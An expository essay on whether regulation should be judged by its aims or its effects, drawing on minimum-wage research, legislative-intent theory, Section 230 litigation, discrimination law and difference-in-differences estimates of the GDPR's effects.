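# Judging regulation by its aims or by its effects, and what follows for governing technology firms

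## The question and the terms it needs

A regulation is a rule that a government makes and enforces to change how people or firms behave. People who argue over whether a regulation is good often use different standards. Some judge it by what its makers wanted to achieve, others by what happened once it was in force. The economist Milton Friedman favoured judging by results in a 1975 interview on *The Open Mind*, a public affairs television programme hosted by Richard Heffner. He said it was a great mistake "to judge policies and programs by their intentions rather than their results". Public stations across the United States aired the interview on December 7, according to the notes to *Maintaining a Free Society*, a clip from it.

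Friedman's example was the minimum wage. In the passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, he divided its supporters into two groups. The "do-gooders" believe that a floor of $2 or $2.50 an hour helps poor people. The special interests, meaning trade unions and above all craft unions, want the law for their own reasons and use the do-gooders as a front. Friedman thought the law did the reverse of what the do-gooders hoped, because workers whose skills do not justify the legal wage end up without a job. As evidence he pointed to teenagers, whose unemployment rate was more than twice the overall rate.

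That figure proves little on its own. Teenagers are new to work and change jobs often, so their unemployment would probably be above average with or without a wage floor. Friedman needed to compare teenage employment under the law with what it would have been in the same years without the law, which nobody can observe. Economists have since spent decades trying to estimate it, often by comparing American states that raised their minimum wage with states that did not.

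Their results are kinder to the minimum wage than Friedman was, though economists still dispute them. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, gathered estimates from 88 studies of how far employment changes for each 1% rise in the affected workers' pay. The median among the 72 studies in academic journals was −0.13. In other words, a law that raises pay by 10% cuts employment by about 1.3%, and the lost jobs cancel about 13% of what workers could have gained. A more recent comparison, by Dube, in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, covers restaurants from 2013 to 2025. Pay grew about 7.7% more in the states that raised their minimum than in those that stayed at the federal floor, while the number of restaurant jobs per head differed by only 0.3%. (The margin of error was 3.3 points either way, so a loss of 3% is still possible.)

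Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, disagree. They reworked two prominent studies that had found little or no job loss, using the same data sources and general method, and found significant losses, larger in restaurants than elsewhere. One of their objections is that the earlier of the two studies counted jobs as a share of the current population, which they find tends to fall when minimum wages rise. If a town goes from 60 jobs and 100 people to 57 jobs and 95 people, the share stays at 60% even though the town has lost three jobs. Dube's restaurant comparison also counts jobs per head, so the same objection may apply to it.

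On this evidence, Friedman was probably right that minimum wages cost some jobs, and probably wrong that they do the opposite of what their supporters intend. If lost jobs cancel an eighth of the gain, low-paid workers as a group still come out ahead, although those who lose their jobs do not. In a 1953 essay, Friedman also hoped that such evidence would eventually remove most disagreement over policy. The economist Richard McKenzie, in the Cato Institute's *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage*, agrees with Friedman on the theory but calls this hope "dead wrong". His best illustration is California's $20 minimum for fast-food workers, which by one estimate cut employment in the sector by 2.7%, or 18,000 jobs. Supporters of such laws quote the percentage, which sounds smaller than the number of jobs that opponents quote. People who agree to judge a law by its results can still disagree about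 which results count and how much each one matters.

### From aim to outcome

"Intentions" and "results" can each refer to several things, which is part of the trouble. A hypothetical law helps to distinguish these things. Suppose legislators want people to lose less money to online scam advertisements, so they pass a law requiring any platform with more than a million users to take down an advertisement within 24 hours of a user reporting it as a scam.

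The *stated aim* of a law is the goal that its text or sponsors give for it, which here is to reduce the money lost to fraud. A *motive* is a person's or firm's reason for backing or opposing the law, and it may differ from the stated aim. Banks might back this law because they have to refund the victims. A very large platform might back it because it already employs thousands of reviewers and its smaller rivals do not.

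Once the law is in force, a platform might hire more reviewers. It might, more cheaply, set its software to delete every advertisement that anyone reports. Or it might place the report button three menus deep, so that fewer reports start the 24-hour clock. All of these comply with the rule as written. The law's *output* is what it directly produces, namely advertisements taken down and compliance reports sent to the regulator. The *outcome* is the change in people's lives or in markets that legislators wanted the output to bring about, which here is people keeping their savings. Evaluators have long distinguished between the two. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, under which researchers collect separate data on inputs (a programme's budget, for example), processes,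 outputs and outcomes.

Any step in this chain can fail, including the first, from aim to rule. If most victims don't realise an advertisement is a scam until their money has gone, few will report it in time, and a rule that depends on reports will miss most of the fraud. Legislators may not look hard for such a flaw. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* notes that governments have long tended to use evidence to justify decisions they have already taken.

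The next link in the chain, from the rule to what firms do about it, depends on enforcement. After a hostel fire in Latvia killed nine people in 2021, a government working group found that owners could refuse to let fire inspectors in, so the country had safety rules but no sure way of checking that anyone followed them. A 2022 amendment let officials close a building whose owner blocked an inspection three times in a row. In the example of the buried report button, the chain breaks a little later, because the platform meets every deadline but hardly any advertisements come down.

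Even a large output may do little for the outcome, since scammers can post the same advertisement from a new account within the hour. The same OECD chapter gives a milder, real case, Britain's rule that owners must have their dogs microchipped. Government reviewers found that more lost dogs were getting back to their owners, which was the main objective. They found no evidence that the rule had achieved its other objectives of less cruelty to dogs, a safer public and better breeding conditions. Whether the rule succeeded depends on which of its stated aims one judges it by.

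Laws also have *side effects*, which are effects, good or bad, that were not part of the stated aim. If the platform deletes whatever anyone reports, a dishonest shopkeeper can get a competitor's advertisements removed by reporting them, which is a bad side effect. Advertisements for fake medicines might disappear along with the financial scams, which would be a good side effect.

A law's *actual effect* is the difference between what happened under the law and the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without it. People often use "effect" more loosely, for whatever happened next. Suppose that scam advertisements cost the public $100 million in the year before a law and $110 million in the year after. Suppose also that new tools for faking celebrity endorsements were spreading at the time, and that losses would have reached $130 million without the law. The law then saved the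 public $20 million, though an opponent will say it failed because losses rose. Researchers have to estimate the $130 million because nobody can observe it.

A *foreseeable effect* is one that a careful person could have predicted, along with its probability, from what people knew when legislators made the law. Anyone who had watched shops post fake reviews of each other could have guessed that some traders would file false reports. A wave of fraud that relied on technology nobody had yet invented would not be foreseeable. A foreseeable effect may never happen. If false reports had a one-in-five chance of ruining honest traders, that risk was a drawback of passing the law, even if the traders turn out to be fine.

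### Why purposeful action surprises people

In a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the American sociologist Robert K. Merton tried to explain why actions so often fail to have their intended effects. He considered deliberate actions, in which somebody has a motive and chooses among alternatives, and listed five causes. The first is ignorance, since nobody can know everything that bears on a decision. The second is error, as when people misread a problem or apply a habit that worked in the past to a situation it doesn't fit. Third, people may want an immediate result so much that they disregard what will follow later. Fourth, a basic value may require or forbid an action whatever its long-run results. Fifth, a prediction can defeat itself, because people who hear a warning may act on it and prevent what they feared.

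These causes reflect differently on the people who made a law. Ignorance can excuse them if nobody could have known better, but haste for a quick result usually can't. Legislators who ban something on principle may have foreseen the consequences and decided that the principle mattered more, so it would be odd to call the result a miscalculation. A self-defeating prediction makes a law harder to judge in hindsight. If a loud warning about scams makes the public wary, fraud stays low and the law starts to look unnecessary.

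Merton wrote that no blanket statement for or against the practicability of all social planning was justified. Friedman went further in the interview, saying that programmes for the poor "almost always" have effects opposite to those their well-meaning sponsors want. One example is not enough to support that claim, because showing how often something happens requires a count across many laws.

### What the judgement is for

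People also judge laws for different purposes, which explains some of the disagreement over standards. A legislator may be deciding whether to pass a law or, years later, whether to keep it. A voter may want to know whether the people who wrote it deserve blame. A judge has to decide whether it is lawful.

A law has no results before it passes, so Friedman's advice cannot apply as it stands. The OECD calls any new rule an "experiment", and legislators can only compare the likely effects of their options in advance, including doing nothing. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts that babies are safer in their own aeroplane seats than on an adult's lap. A ban on lap travel would therefore have had a good aim, but the agency declined to impose one because of a side effect it predicted. The price of an extra seat would push some families to drive, and the agency expected about 60 more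 deaths on the roads for every child that the ban saved in the air.

Friedman's advice best fits the decision whether to keep a law, because by then there is a record to examine. But that record is only a guide to the law's future effects. If platforms have already spent heavily on systems for reviewing advertisements, repeal will not give them the money back, so a law that was a mistake to pass may be worth keeping. A law that was right to pass can also stop being worth keeping, if it has achieved its purpose and still costs money.

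How much blame regulators deserve depends on what they knew, what they could have found out and why they acted, so it can't be judged from the outcome alone. In 2011 the Australian government suspended live cattle exports without any impact assessment, and the OECD reports lasting economic damage to the industry. Even if the industry had recovered within a month, it would have been fair to criticise the government for not assessing the impact first.

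Courts ask an even narrower question. In *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), drug makers and others challenged a European ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The European Court of Justice examined whether the ban was proportionate, roughly whether its burdens were in scale with its aim, and recognised that the legislature had discretion in the field. It held that the ban did not breach legal certainty merely because scientists disagreed about whether the hormones were harmless. A court that works this way can correctly uphold a law that later does no good.

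Legislators could therefore have been right to pass the scam-advertisement law given the evidence at the time, its drafters could be blameless, a court could have upheld it, and legislators could still be right to repeal it now. Single definitions of failure tend to hide these distinctions. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, write that regulation fails when it misses its stated objectives or does net social harm. That is a reasonable test for a law already in force, though its two criteria can conflict, as when a law misses its objective but does a lot of good by accident. The test does not settle who is to blame or whether the law was lawful.

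### Why technology firms make the question pressing

All of this applies to hostels and dogs as well as software, but a rule's aim is harder to turn into the intended outcome with technology firms than with most others, partly because they can change their products so quickly. A platform can redesign its report button for every user in an afternoon, while legislators may need years to amend a statute. Carvão and colleagues use the established name for this gap, the "pacing problem", and warn that too much regulation can lead firms to move activity to countries with looser rules, or to design around a rule in ways that keep the risk and make it harder to see. Moving is easier for a company that serves its customers over the internet than for one that runs a hostel.

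The platform's records show who saw a scam advertisement, who clicked on it and how many honest advertisements the software deleted by mistake, but the regulator sees only what the law obliges the platform to hand over. The OECD advises governments to work out what information they will need from firms while they are still designing a rule, but fewer than half of its members build clear benchmarks and indicators into their rules at that stage. If the scam-advertisement law doesn't require the platform to share those records, the regulator will be able to measure little beyond the number of takedowns.

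## What a law's intention is, and when it should count

People who want to judge a law by its intention use that word for at least three things, and the hypothetical scam-advertisement law has all of them. The first is its stated aim, which is to reduce the money that people lose to fraud. The second is the motives of the legislators who voted for it. One might have felt sorry for the victims, while another wanted to look tough before an election. The third is the purpose that a reasonable reader would find in the text without knowing anything about those legislators, which we can call the law's *textual purpose*. For example, a rule that makes platforms remove reported scams within 24 hours is evidently a way to keep scams out of public view.

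Everyone relies on textual purpose, often without noticing. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, gives the example of the War Powers Resolution, an American law under which the president must end certain uses of the armed forces within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". On a hyper-literal reading, Congress met that condition when it declared war on Japan in 1941, so the limit would never apply again. Nobody reads the law that way, because its point is obviously to stop presidents from fighting long wars without Congress's consent.

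Even judges who distrust talk of intention accept this much. Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court justice best known for textualism, called it "objectified" intent. Textualism is the view that judges should follow the enacted words, whatever legislators hoped for. Oliver Wendell Holmes was blunter in 1899, saying "we ask only what the statute means", a remark that Lawrence Solan quotes.

A stated aim can matter even if nobody who voted for the law believed in it. Bernard Bell, a law professor, argues that legislators owe the public an explanation of the laws they pass. On this view, the explanation deserves legal weight because they gave it publicly, whether or not it reflects what they privately wanted. Similarly, someone who promises to repay a loan still owes the money even if they never meant to repay it.

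### Whether a legislature can intend anything

Motives are harder to attribute to a law, because so many people vote on it. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made the best-known version of this argument in a 1992 article, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'". He assumes that preferences and reasons belong to individual legislators, so any intention of Congress as a whole would have to be some combination of theirs. He then argues that voting does not reliably produce such a combination.

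Suppose three equal factions are choosing among the 24-hour takedown rule, a rule that makes banks refund victims, and no law at all. The first faction ranks them in that order. The second prefers refunds, then no law, then takedowns, which it regards as censorship. The third prefers no law, then takedowns, then refunds, which it thinks would ruin small banks. Two of the three factions prefer takedowns to refunds, two prefer refunds to no law, and two prefer no law to takedowns. Each option loses to another, so the result depends on the order of the votes, and it would be odd to call it the will of the majority. If the chair holds a vote between refunds and no law, and then between the winner and takedowns, the result is the takedown rule. If the chair starts with takedowns against refunds, and then puts the winner against no law, the result is no law.

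Shepsle's other premise is that legislators may support the same bill for different reasons. One may vote for it because she expects it to work, while another may expect it to fail but vote for it to have something to show voters. The vote shows only that a majority preferred the bill to no bill. Shepsle concludes that there is "not a single legislative intent, but rather many legislators' intents".

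Legislators sometimes write their disagreement into the law on purpose. Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, imagine a clean-air bill that needs the votes of two factions. One insists on unqualified protection of the air, while the other insists on permitting some pollution where the air is pristine. Neither can vote for a bill that contains only the other's wording, so they put both into the statute as separate titles, knowing that the two may conflict. Each faction is gambling on the courts, much as someone might choose a 50-50 chance of $100 over a certain $50. Congress never had a single intention about which title should prevail, so a judge cannot resolve the conflict by looking for one.

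Large bills also make a law's intention harder to identify, because legislators usually vote on the whole package. A majority for the package need not support any particular title in it. One faction may have accepted a title it disliked in exchange for another faction's votes.

These arguments have persuaded people well beyond Shepsle's own field. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, points out that several rival schools of legal thought agree that Congress has no subjective intention about the difficult issues that tend to end up in court. The claim is only about difficult issues. Presumably almost everyone who voted for the scam-advertisement law knew it was about scams, but few will have had any view on whether it covers an advertisement for a real product at a dishonest price.

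Some critics deny that cycles like the one above are common. The legal scholars Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey noted that the theory predicts far more arbitrary and unstable lawmaking than Congress displays. Shepsle's side can answer that committees and rules of procedure hide the cycles without removing the preferences that cause them. The linguist Timothy Grinsell replies that one person who weighs several criteria can also have cyclic preferences, and nobody concludes that such a person has no intentions. Other scholars try to recover an intention from the record. In *Legislative Intent*, McNollgast (the joint pen name of the scholars McCubbins, Noll and Weingast) treat a statute as the bargain of the coalition that enacted it, and look for statements that their speakers had reason not to fake. For example, a committee chair who misdescribes the bargain will find it harder to make the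 next one. Jorgensen and Shepsle accept this logic but note that it is weak for a chair who is about to retire.

A more fundamental reply is that a group's intention is not the sum of its members' intentions. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side through a park each intend to walk through it, but they are not taking a walk together in the way a couple on a date are. According to many philosophers, the couple are walking together because each intends that *we* walk, each knows that the other intends this, and they adjust their pace to each other. The legal philosopher Richard Ekins argues that a legislature is a group with intentions of this kind, and New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* accepts his argument that adding up members' intentions was the wrong approach from the start.

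Doerfler accepts this account of groups but doubts that Congress fits it. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they have all agreed to leave legal strategy to its general counsel. Members of Congress have not agreed to treat a sponsor's view of a bill as their own, and he thinks they share little more than the intention to enact the text. He therefore treats talk of what Congress wanted as a useful fiction, in which readers pretend that a single author wrote the statute and ask what that author must have been trying to do. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* is less sceptical. It argues that groups like Congress do make decisions, and that evidence about a decision's context can reveal its meaning without anyone having to imagine a collective mind.

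Doerfler's position seems the strongest of these for the US Congress, though it differs little in practice from the last one. Under both, readers look to the text and its public setting rather than to private motives. In a parliament where one party holds a majority and its members vote as the government tells them, the comparison with a company is probably better, and a minister's account of a bill deserves more weight.

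### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, proposed ignoring intentions. He worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems control and regulate themselves, and by 1979 he was using the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He said there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. He gave the example of a car company that supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops. The company may have seen this as a way to tie up less money in stock, but Beer, who was waiting for his car, saw a system for not supplying spare parts. He admitted that the observer assigns the purpose, but wrote, in a line that Quality Digest reprints, that a good observer will do so from the system's "actions and thus from the resultant state".

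Others have since turned this into a claim about design. Anil Dash's essay *Systems* (2024) recommends assuming that a system's outputs are precisely what it was designed to produce, so that "the machine is never broken". If we applied this to laws, no law could fail. If scam losses stayed the same after the takedown law, we would have to conclude that the law was meant to leave them unchanged.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in 2025. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the title uses the maxim's initials), he considers a cancer hospital that cures about two-thirds of its patients. If curing two-thirds were its purpose, managers who saw the rate rising to 70% would try to bring it back down. They would not, because the hospital is trying to cure as many people as possible, and cancer is hard to cure. For Alexander, a purpose is something that helps to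 predict behaviour. Anyone who knows that Iran's intelligence service aims to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme can predict that it will interview security staff and try to intercept Israeli messages, even though it has repeatedly failed to keep the agents out.

Alexander also objects to how people choose which effect to call the purpose. New York's buses carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide. Someone who dislikes the bus system can call the emissions its purpose, and the maxim gives no reason to pick one effect over the other. The problem gets worse when the "system" is several organisations working against each other. In San Francisco, by his account, some groups build homeless shelters while others oppose making people use them. Each does roughly what it claims to do, and homelessness persists partly because they cancel each other out, although none of them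 aims to preserve it.

In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, Aashish Reddy defends a limited version of the maxim. He distinguishes the goals that people have from the purposes that systems have. A bird's wings are for flying, although nobody had that goal. An institution's founders, leaders and staff may all have different goals, and there is no obvious way to choose one set as the institution's purpose. Shepsle's problem therefore applies here too. Reddy thinks the maxim works where a system's own incentives produce the bad result, and fails where the task is simply hard. People in a civil service may hope to bring about rapid change, but if it rewards caution, it is set up to produce caution, and different rewards would produce something else.

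Alexander would say the same civil service has the goal of rapid change but incentives that prevent it. Alexander and Reddy agree on the facts. Alexander's wording is better for judging laws, because people need to be able to say that a law failed at its aim. But Reddy's distinction between hard tasks and bad incentives is worth keeping, because whether redrafting a law would help depends on which of them made it fail.

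Beer's maxim is most useful as advice about evidence, which is to look first at what a law does and not assume that it does what its title promises. Long failure is weak evidence of bad faith unless the people in charge knew about the flaw and could easily have fixed it. Suppose that of 100 laws that fail, 10 were shams from the start and 90 were sincere. Five years later, legislators have left 9 of the shams unrepaired and, because legislatures are slow, 54 of the sincere laws too. Only one in seven of the 63 unrepaired laws is a sham. Now suppose that the flaw in each law is well known and one line of text would fix it, so that legislators have left only 9 of the sincere laws unrepaired. Half of the 18 unrepaired laws are then shams. Readers may also overestimate how many shams there are to begin with, since Walmsley and O'Madagain found in *The 'Worst Motive' Fallacy* that people tend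 to expect others to act on the worse of two motives.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, is a good test of these distinctions because people on every side of the debate over it claim to know its purpose. Its central sentence bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posts there. If a user defames a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the forum. A separate provision protects services that remove material in good faith. In 1995, a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling gave other services a reason not to moderate at all.

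Congress stated its aims in the statute. They include promoting the development of the internet, preserving a "vibrant and competitive free market" for online services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", encouraging tools that give users control over what they see, and removing disincentives to filtering technology that helps parents. These aims sometimes conflict. The statute protects services from liability for other people's posts even if they filter nothing, which serves the aim of a free market better than the aim of helping parents.

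The motives are even less uniform. Senators had backed a ban on sending indecent material to minors online. In the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed what became Section 230 as an alternative that relied on companies and parents. Negotiators from the two chambers put both measures into the final version of a much larger telecommunications bill. This resembles the hypothetical bargain in Jorgensen and Shepsle's clean-air example. The Supreme Court struck down the core of the indecency ban in 1997, so Section 230 is now taken to represent what Congress intended, even though Congress voted for both measures.

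Judges have therefore had to work from textual purpose, and they have not agreed about it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its protection even after someone has told it about a defamatory post. The court reasoned that Congress had wanted to prevent lawsuits from chilling online speech, and that services would otherwise delete whatever anyone complained about. In 2008 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, decided a case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that close cases should go in favour of immunity, so that websites would not suffer "death by ten thousand duck-bites", meaning endless small lawsuits. (The site still lost in part, because it had itself required users to answer questions that could break housing law.)

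In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed the protection. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) reports that a panel held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. The difference mostly affects when a company can appeal. If a trial judge refuses to dismiss the case, a company with immunity from suit can appeal at once, while a company without it may have to go through the whole trial first. More than 3,000 lawsuits against Meta, TikTok and other companies can now proceed.

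Both the panel and its critics appealed to what Congress intended. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who wrote the opinion, relied partly on the drafting history. The House bill did not contain the sentence that bars lawsuits inconsistent with Section 230. Negotiators added it later, among what they called "minor modifications". The panel took this as a sign that Congress was repeating itself to be safe, not creating a new immunity. Techdirt answers that Cox and Wyden have both said Kozinski understood the law correctly.

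Neither argument is very strong. Cox and Wyden were two members out of 535, and they endorsed Kozinski's reading more than a decade after the vote. Drafting history has problems too, and Solan lists the standard objections, including that Congress never enacted it and that someone may have planted a remark in it to influence judges. Techdirt is more convincing about consequences. If a small website can't afford to defend even a lawsuit it would almost certainly win, it will delete the post, regardless of what anyone intended in 1996.

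Judges were also divided in *CCIA v. Paxton*, which the platforms won in July 2026. The ruling blocks a Texas law requiring them to monitor and filter content. Judge James Ho dissented, and Calvert (2026) warns in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred* that Ho's approach would undermine Section 230's protection.

Defenders of Section 230 now base much of their case on its effects. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, says that Meta can afford to fight the lawsuits but that smaller services will have an incentive to take down users' speech. Doctorow (2026), in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, argues that small, well-run communities are especially vulnerable to legal threats, so weakening the law would protect the largest platform from competition. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout takes the opposite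 view in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She points out that liability made cars safer. Section 230, she writes, blocked ordinary negligence and product-liability law for three decades, and technology executives and investors grew used to operating outside those laws.

These claims are compatible, since the law could have protected small forums and also spared large platforms the pressure that made car makers improve their products. The comparison with cars fits best when people sue over the design of the platform itself, as many of the plaintiffs against Meta and TikTok are doing. It fits less well when they sue over users' posts, because a forum doesn't write those posts the way a car maker builds a car. Nobody knows how large either effect has been, because nobody has observed an American internet without Section 230. The law's stated aims don't help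 to estimate these effects. The internet developed after 1996, as Congress hoped, but it also developed in countries that had no such law.

### Reasons to give intention weight anyway

One reason to judge a law by its intention as well as its effects is that laws can insult people. Suppose two cities each close the same kind of park for a year. One says the paths need repair, while the other announces that the minority who use the park are dirty. Residents lose the same access in both cities, but most people would think the second city had done something worse.

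Anderson and Pildes (2000) try to explain this judgement in *Expressive Theories of Law*. They regard the democratic state as a collective agent, responsible for what its actions express as well as for what they cause. Their examples come from American constitutional law, including equality and the rule against establishing a religion. Shepsle's argument weakens this view less than one might expect, because what an act expresses depends on its public meaning. The second city insults the park's users even if half the councillors privately wanted to save money on gardeners.

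The strongest objection is that any insult that matters will show up among the law's effects. If the park's users feel degraded, or their neighbours start to treat them worse, anyone who judges the law by its effects can count that harm. If nobody reads the announcement, it is hard to say who is worse off. A defender can reply that some wrongs make nobody worse off, as when a man secretly despises a friend who never finds out. That is a fair answer about friendship, but a weak reason to keep or repeal a law. People also often disagree about a law's public meaning. A law that makes websites check users' ages may express concern for children to one parent and distrust of adults to another reader. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, the leading sceptic, had criticised theories about the linguistic meaning of laws. Anderson and Pildes replied that they held no such theory, and Adler agreed that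 the two sides had "failed to join issue", so the exchange settled little.

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral thought, gives intention a different role. It permits some harms that people foresee but do not intend. In a comment that Alexander reprints, Leah Libresco Sargeant applies it to a pregnant woman with an infection that will kill her unless doctors deliver her baby too early for it to survive. The doctors may deliver the baby on three conditions. Delivery must not be wrong in itself. They must not intend the baby's death, either as a goal or as a means. And the good must outweigh the harm, the circumstances must be grave enough to justify the harm, and the doctors must take care to minimize it.

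Sargeant suggests testing the second condition by asking whether the system would gladly switch to a way of doing the good without the harm. The test also works for institutions. A cancer hospital would gladly switch to a treatment that worked as well as chemotherapy without making patients sick. Legislators who passed the scam-advertisement law in good faith would welcome software that never deleted an honest advertisement, but a legislator who hoped the deletions would drive small traders out of business would not.

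Alexander's reply returns to Shepsle's argument. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive. The board, the donors and the junior staff would all make the switch, but the chief executive would refuse. Because the charity's actions are a compromise among them, it is unclear what "the charity" would do. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected more generally that whether an act is permissible should not depend on what is in the mind of the person doing it. Two legislators may vote for the same bill against scams, one to protect victims and the other to hurt small traders. The bill will have the same effects either way, so their motives affect what the public should think of each of them, and perhaps whether to re-elect them, but not whether the bill should pass. Double effect is still relevant to that decision because it includes a duty to keep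 the harm small, which legislators can meet only if they look for side effects in advance.

American discrimination law judges some questions by purpose and others by effect. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force challenged a verbal skills test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants did. They did not claim that anyone intended this. The Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect does not by itself violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Challengers must show a discriminatory purpose, although an unequal effect can be part of the evidence for one. The justices worried that a rule based on effects alone might invalidate many taxes, welfare programmes and licensing laws that fall more heavily on poorer groups.

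Five years earlier, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Court had taken the other approach to a statute, the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Duke Power, an electricity company, had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When the Act took effect, the company began to require aptitude tests, alongside a high-school diploma, for the better jobs. In North Carolina, where it operated, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, and the company had never shown that the diploma or the tests measured the ability to do the work. Lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that this did not matter, because Congress had directed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could keep a requirement with an unequal effect only if the business needed it.

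Officials can get around the purpose test by keeping quiet about their motives. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), a case about a Mississippi city that closed its public swimming pools after a court told it to desegregate them, the Supreme Court thought it somewhat futile to strike down a law for its supporters' bad motives, since the same legislators could pass it again and give better reasons. Even when officials speak, judges may disagree about what they meant. In *Mullin v. Doe*, decided in June 2026, the Court's majority found no racial motive in the Trump administration's decision to end protection from deportation for Haitians, and treated the president's remarks as objections to immigration. A hostile commentary in Techdirt calls the same remarks openly racist.

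Under the effects test, an employer who fears lawsuits may quietly hire by quota, because almost any hiring requirement will favour some groups over others. The defence of business need limits that risk, but it requires judges to decide what a business needs. On balance, a purpose test is appropriate for deciding whether officials have wronged someone, but it will miss many barriers that nobody intended. The effects test in *Griggs* is the better model for finding and removing those barriers.

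### Intention as a guide to the next amendment

Intention also helps predict whether legislators will repair a law that fails at first, as laws often do. Even a strict follower of Friedman could accept this use. If the sponsors of the scam-advertisement law wanted to protect victims, they will probably respond to the buried report button by telling platforms where to put it, but if they only wanted publicity, they will probably do nothing. A voter who has to judge the law in its first year, with few results to go on, therefore has good reason to care what its sponsors intended.

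This applies Alexander's point about Iranian intelligence to a parliament, and it requires an aim that lasts longer than a single vote. *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* treats the legislature as a stable entity over time, so that later members can take up more or less the same aim as the original ones. The history of *Griggs* fits this account. In 1989 the Supreme Court made such cases much harder for workers to win, in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*. Two years later Congress passed a new Civil Rights Act, and one of its stated purposes was to restore the concept of business necessity from *Griggs*. Anyone who took the aim of the 1964 Act seriously could have predicted this in 1989, even though most of the legislators who voted for the 1964 Act had left.

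Section 230 is a harder case. Wyden is still in the Senate and would presumably like to restore early dismissal after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. But Cox left Congress in 2005, and much of the discussion there is now about reforming or repealing the section. The aims of current members would be a better guide to the next amendment than anything Congress wrote in 1996.

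## What counts as an effect of a law

Section 230 is especially hard to evaluate because it covers the whole United States. A law's effects are easier to estimate when it applies in only some places, because the others give some idea of what would have happened without it.

Imagine that an EU privacy law takes effect, and that over the next few months the number of EU websites using a certain tracking tool falls from 100 to 85. A simple before-and-after comparison credits the law with the whole drop of 15. But in a group of comparable websites outside the EU, the number using the tool falls from 100 to 95 over the same months, perhaps because a better tool has come out. A method called *difference-in-differences* subtracts the second change from the first:

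effect = (EU after − EU before) − (non-EU after − non-EU before)

effect = (85 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15 − (−5) = −10

On this estimate, the law made 10 websites drop the tool, and another 5 would have dropped it anyway.

The estimate is right only if, without the law, the number would have changed by the same amount in the EU as elsewhere. Economists call this the *parallel trends* assumption. They can't test it directly, because they can't observe what would have happened in the EU without the law. But they can check whether the number changed similarly in both places before the law. If it did, the assumption is more plausible, though not proven.

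The assumption can fail in several ways. A large European publisher might go bankrupt in the same month and shut down its websites. The law might also affect the control group. If 3 of the 5 non-EU websites that dropped the tool did so because they had European visitors and feared a fine, only 2 would have dropped it without the law, and the true effect is −13. Or firms might act early. If 4 EU websites removed the tool a month before the researchers took their first count, the estimate would not include them.

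The estimated effect also depends on the units. If the number of EU websites fell from 100 to 85 while the number of non-EU websites fell from 200 to 190, the effect is −5 websites when we compare counts (−15 minus −10) but −10 percentage points when we compare percentage changes (−15% minus −5%). The right measure depends on whether the background trend would have removed the same number of EU websites or the same proportion, which nobody can observe.

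### Estimating the effects of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018, two years after the EU adopted it. Its stated aims include protecting Europeans' personal data and harmonising privacy law across the member states. Firms need a legal basis for using personal data, which for online tracking usually means the person's consent. They must also limit the data they process and let people see, correct and erase their own data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The law also covers foreign firms that serve Europeans, so a control group is hard to find.

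Aridor, Che and Salz came closest to the textbook method in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (2023). Their data came from a company that places advertisements on travel websites and recognises visitors by their cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Travel companies tend to run a separate website for each country, and most of those the economists could check had changed only their EU versions. The economists compared Britain (then still in the EU), France, Germany, Italy and Spain with the United States, Canada and Russia from April to July 2018. The number of cookies the company saw fell by about 12.5% in the EU countries relative to the others. Cookie numbers in the two groups had moved in parallel before the law, and the result held when they adjusted for seasonal interest in travel.

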